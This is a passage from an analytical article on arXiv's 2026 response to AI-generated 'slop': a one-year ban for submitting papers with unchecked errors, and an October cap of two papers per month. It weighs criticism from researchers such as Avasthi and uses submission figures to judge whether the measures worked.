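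Sigurðsson's exemption for very large particle physics collaborations answers part of this objection, but it does not help a team of eight. arXiv usually can't tell which of the eight used the chatbot, and if it banned only the person responsible, a team could blame its most junior member. Joint liability avoids that and gives every author a reason to read the whole paper before submission. A shorter suspension for co-authors who did not write the faulty passage would be milder, but arXiv would then have to investigate who wrote what, making each case even more work.

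### Using AI to check papers

Kovanovic also thinks that using more AI, for example to check references, may be the answer to AI slop. Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, makes a similar argument in the summary by 澎湃新闻. She says that papers arXiv rejects will become another server's problem, and that servers should use tools to check references and metadata and to test whether a paper's code reproduces its results. Khalil sells automated review, but she is right that rejected papers often move elsewhere.

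Reference checkers still flag too many real references for arXiv to ban people based on their results alone. It would be safer to use them for warnings at submission, when arXiv could show authors any references it can't match and ask them to correct or confirm each one. An author could then clear up a false alarm in a minute rather than be banned for a year, and an author who confirmed a nonexistent work would have a much weaker excuse. But careless authors could use the warnings just to remove the evidence of their carelessness.

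arXiv is interested in such tools but not ready to rely on them. Dietterich told *Nature* that it was testing some moderation methods based on LLMs, and that they were still far from actual use.

### The cap of October 2026

On 1 October, less than five months after the ban, arXiv limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). "Active" presumably means that arXiv has not yet posted or declined the paper. If so, an author with two October papers still on hold in November could submit only one more until arXiv posted or declined one of them.

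The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to its co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) wondered whether the cap also covers revised versions. arXiv limits revisions separately, to one a week after the fifth version.

Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. Boboris said that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so moderators only had to handle the few people far above it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv called the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

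arXiv's reasons were the burden on moderators and staff and the growing number of thin or split-up papers. The ban does little about such papers, because an author can check every word of a paper that has almost nothing in it. Sigurðsson told *Nature* that the cap was meant to protect volunteers, who were handling about 1,000 papers a day. That must be a rounded or older figure, since September's submissions averaged about 1,345 a day. Nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to appear, or roughly three to four days' worth.

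SocArXiv limits each author to one paper a week. Its director, Philip Cohen, told *Nature* that people sometimes have good reasons to upload three papers at once, but that a quick series of papers is usually a sign of AI slop. SocArXiv's rule allows 52 papers a year, compared with 24 under arXiv's, but spreads them out more, since an author can send arXiv two papers on the same day.

### Objections to the cap

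Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, wrote the most detailed criticism of the cap. She had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, organise her complaints into a draft, then argued with it and revised the text. arXiv permits this kind of AI use. She mainly objects that how quickly research becomes public will now depend on how much time moderators have. Someone using AI tools and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days, and the people who work fastest will reach the limit first.

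Few researchers work at that pace yet. Two papers a month is 24 a year, about ten times the average of 2.38 that Kusumegi and colleagues found for arXiv authors in 2022. Their sample left out people with few earlier papers, and their average includes papers that a co-author submitted. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature* that the cap would not hold back research, because producing two preprints a month is already a lot of work. That was true in 2022, but it will become less true as AI takes over more of the work, which is a good reason to keep the cap temporary. Avasthi points out that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting it.

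She also gives examples of ordinary researchers who would be affected, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. The laboratory can have a co-author submit the third paper, but a student who is the sole author of five chapters would need three calendar months to submit them all.

Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. A paper that an author withdraws before it appears does not count. Avasthi argues that this encourages authors to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. arXiv wants people to send only their best work, so it may see some of that caution as a benefit. A drawback is that when a moderator wrongly rejects an unusual but sound paper, the author also loses half of the month's allowance.

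Avasthi also disagrees with arXiv about papers with limited results. She thinks a single figure with its data, a failed experiment or a small change to a method can help other scientists, and that preprint servers exist so that authors can decide when to share such work. But arXiv declined papers that lacked originality or significance even before the surge, and the cap makes it harder to get around that standard by submitting more papers.

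Her strongest point is that the cap applies to everyone, although Dietterich blamed a fairly small proportion of authors. The cap may also miss many of those authors. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland told *Nature* that co-authors could get around it by taking turns to submit, and telescoper expects large collaborations to do so. This is harmless in an honest collaboration, but a paper mill can do it too. The endorsement rule makes it harder for a mill to bring in new submitters, but no harder to use customers who have already posted on arXiv.

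The cap also does little about newcomers, because a thousand people can each submit one worthless paper without exceeding it. Ginsparg blamed newcomers for most of the growth in bad papers when he spoke to Singh in 2025.

Avasthi would prefer arXiv to ask for evidence of the underlying work, such as raw data, code and earlier versions. Papers with this evidence would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. This could work well for experiments and computing, where the records already exist. It suits arXiv's mathematicians and theoretical physicists less well, because many of their papers have no data to attach. arXiv would also have to build the system first, and would still need to decide what to do in the meantime.

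arXiv concedes part of the criticism. Sigurðsson acknowledged to *Nature* that the cap had slowed the appearance of many good papers that followed the rules. But mass submissions delay other people's papers too, as Dietterich pointed out when arXiv introduced the cap. Whether the cap reduces delays overall depends on how many worthless papers it keeps out.

### Submissions after the cap

The first month's total gives little sign that the author cap kept out many papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported on 11 November that arXiv had received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the number per day rose by only about 1%, but both months had 22 weekdays, so the number per weekday rose by the full 4.4%.

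A rise of 4.4% is about what the earlier trend would have produced. Between September 2025 and September 2026, submissions grew by an average of 3.7% a month:

40,363 × 1.037 ≈ 41,900

The actual total was slightly higher. One month is too short to judge the cap, since submissions also vary with the season. September's total may also include papers that moderators later declined. If October's total excludes such papers, the real increase was larger.

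The rise in October submissions is some evidence of how much of the surge came from people submitting in bulk under their own names. Suppose that 1,000 people had each submitted ten papers in September, making 10,000 papers, or about a quarter of the total. Under the cap, they could have submitted at most 2,000 in October. The total would have fallen by 8,000 unless co-authors submitted the rest or other people submitted more. Since the total rose, either bulk submitters accounted for a smaller share than that, or they quickly found others to submit for them, or growth elsewhere made up for the loss.

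Times Higher Education also reported that "prolific" authors say their output can be explained. Some of them could well be right, because a senior scientist who runs a large group can be named on a dozen papers in a month, all submitted by colleagues. Such a person would top a list of authors without reaching the cap, so these lists are a poor way to find the people the cap was meant to stop.

No total for November seems to have been reported by early December.

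### What a rising total says about the ban

October's record number of submissions doesn't show that the one-year ban has failed too. The ban is for submitting unchecked papers, and an author who responds by reading the references carefully still submits a paper. If every author did that, the ban would succeed completely without necessarily reducing submissions.

Bans also remove too few papers to noticeably change the total. If arXiv had rejected all 144 papers a month estimated from the *Lancet* audit, submissions would have fallen by less than 0.4%. Even if each banned author would otherwise have submitted several more papers, ordinary monthly variation would hide the difference.

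The submission counts also can't establish whether the ban had an effect, because there is no arXiv without a ban to compare them with. According to the summary of *Nature*'s report, arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July, then 40,000 in September. Neither the flat months after May nor the rise in September shows how many papers would have been submitted without the ban. September's total might have reached 45,000, or it might have been exactly the same.

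A better test would compare the share of hallucinated references in arXiv papers before and after May 2026 with the share on a server that had no such penalty. If, for example, arXiv's rate rose from 0.4% to 0.5% while the other server's doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, the ban might have helped even though the problem on arXiv had grown. The comparison would work only if authors on the two servers had similar habits and access to the same tools. A fall in the rate might not mean that authors were checking their papers more carefully, because they can delete fake references without checking anything else. From October on, the cap makes the comparison harder, since it may change who submits to arXiv and what they send.
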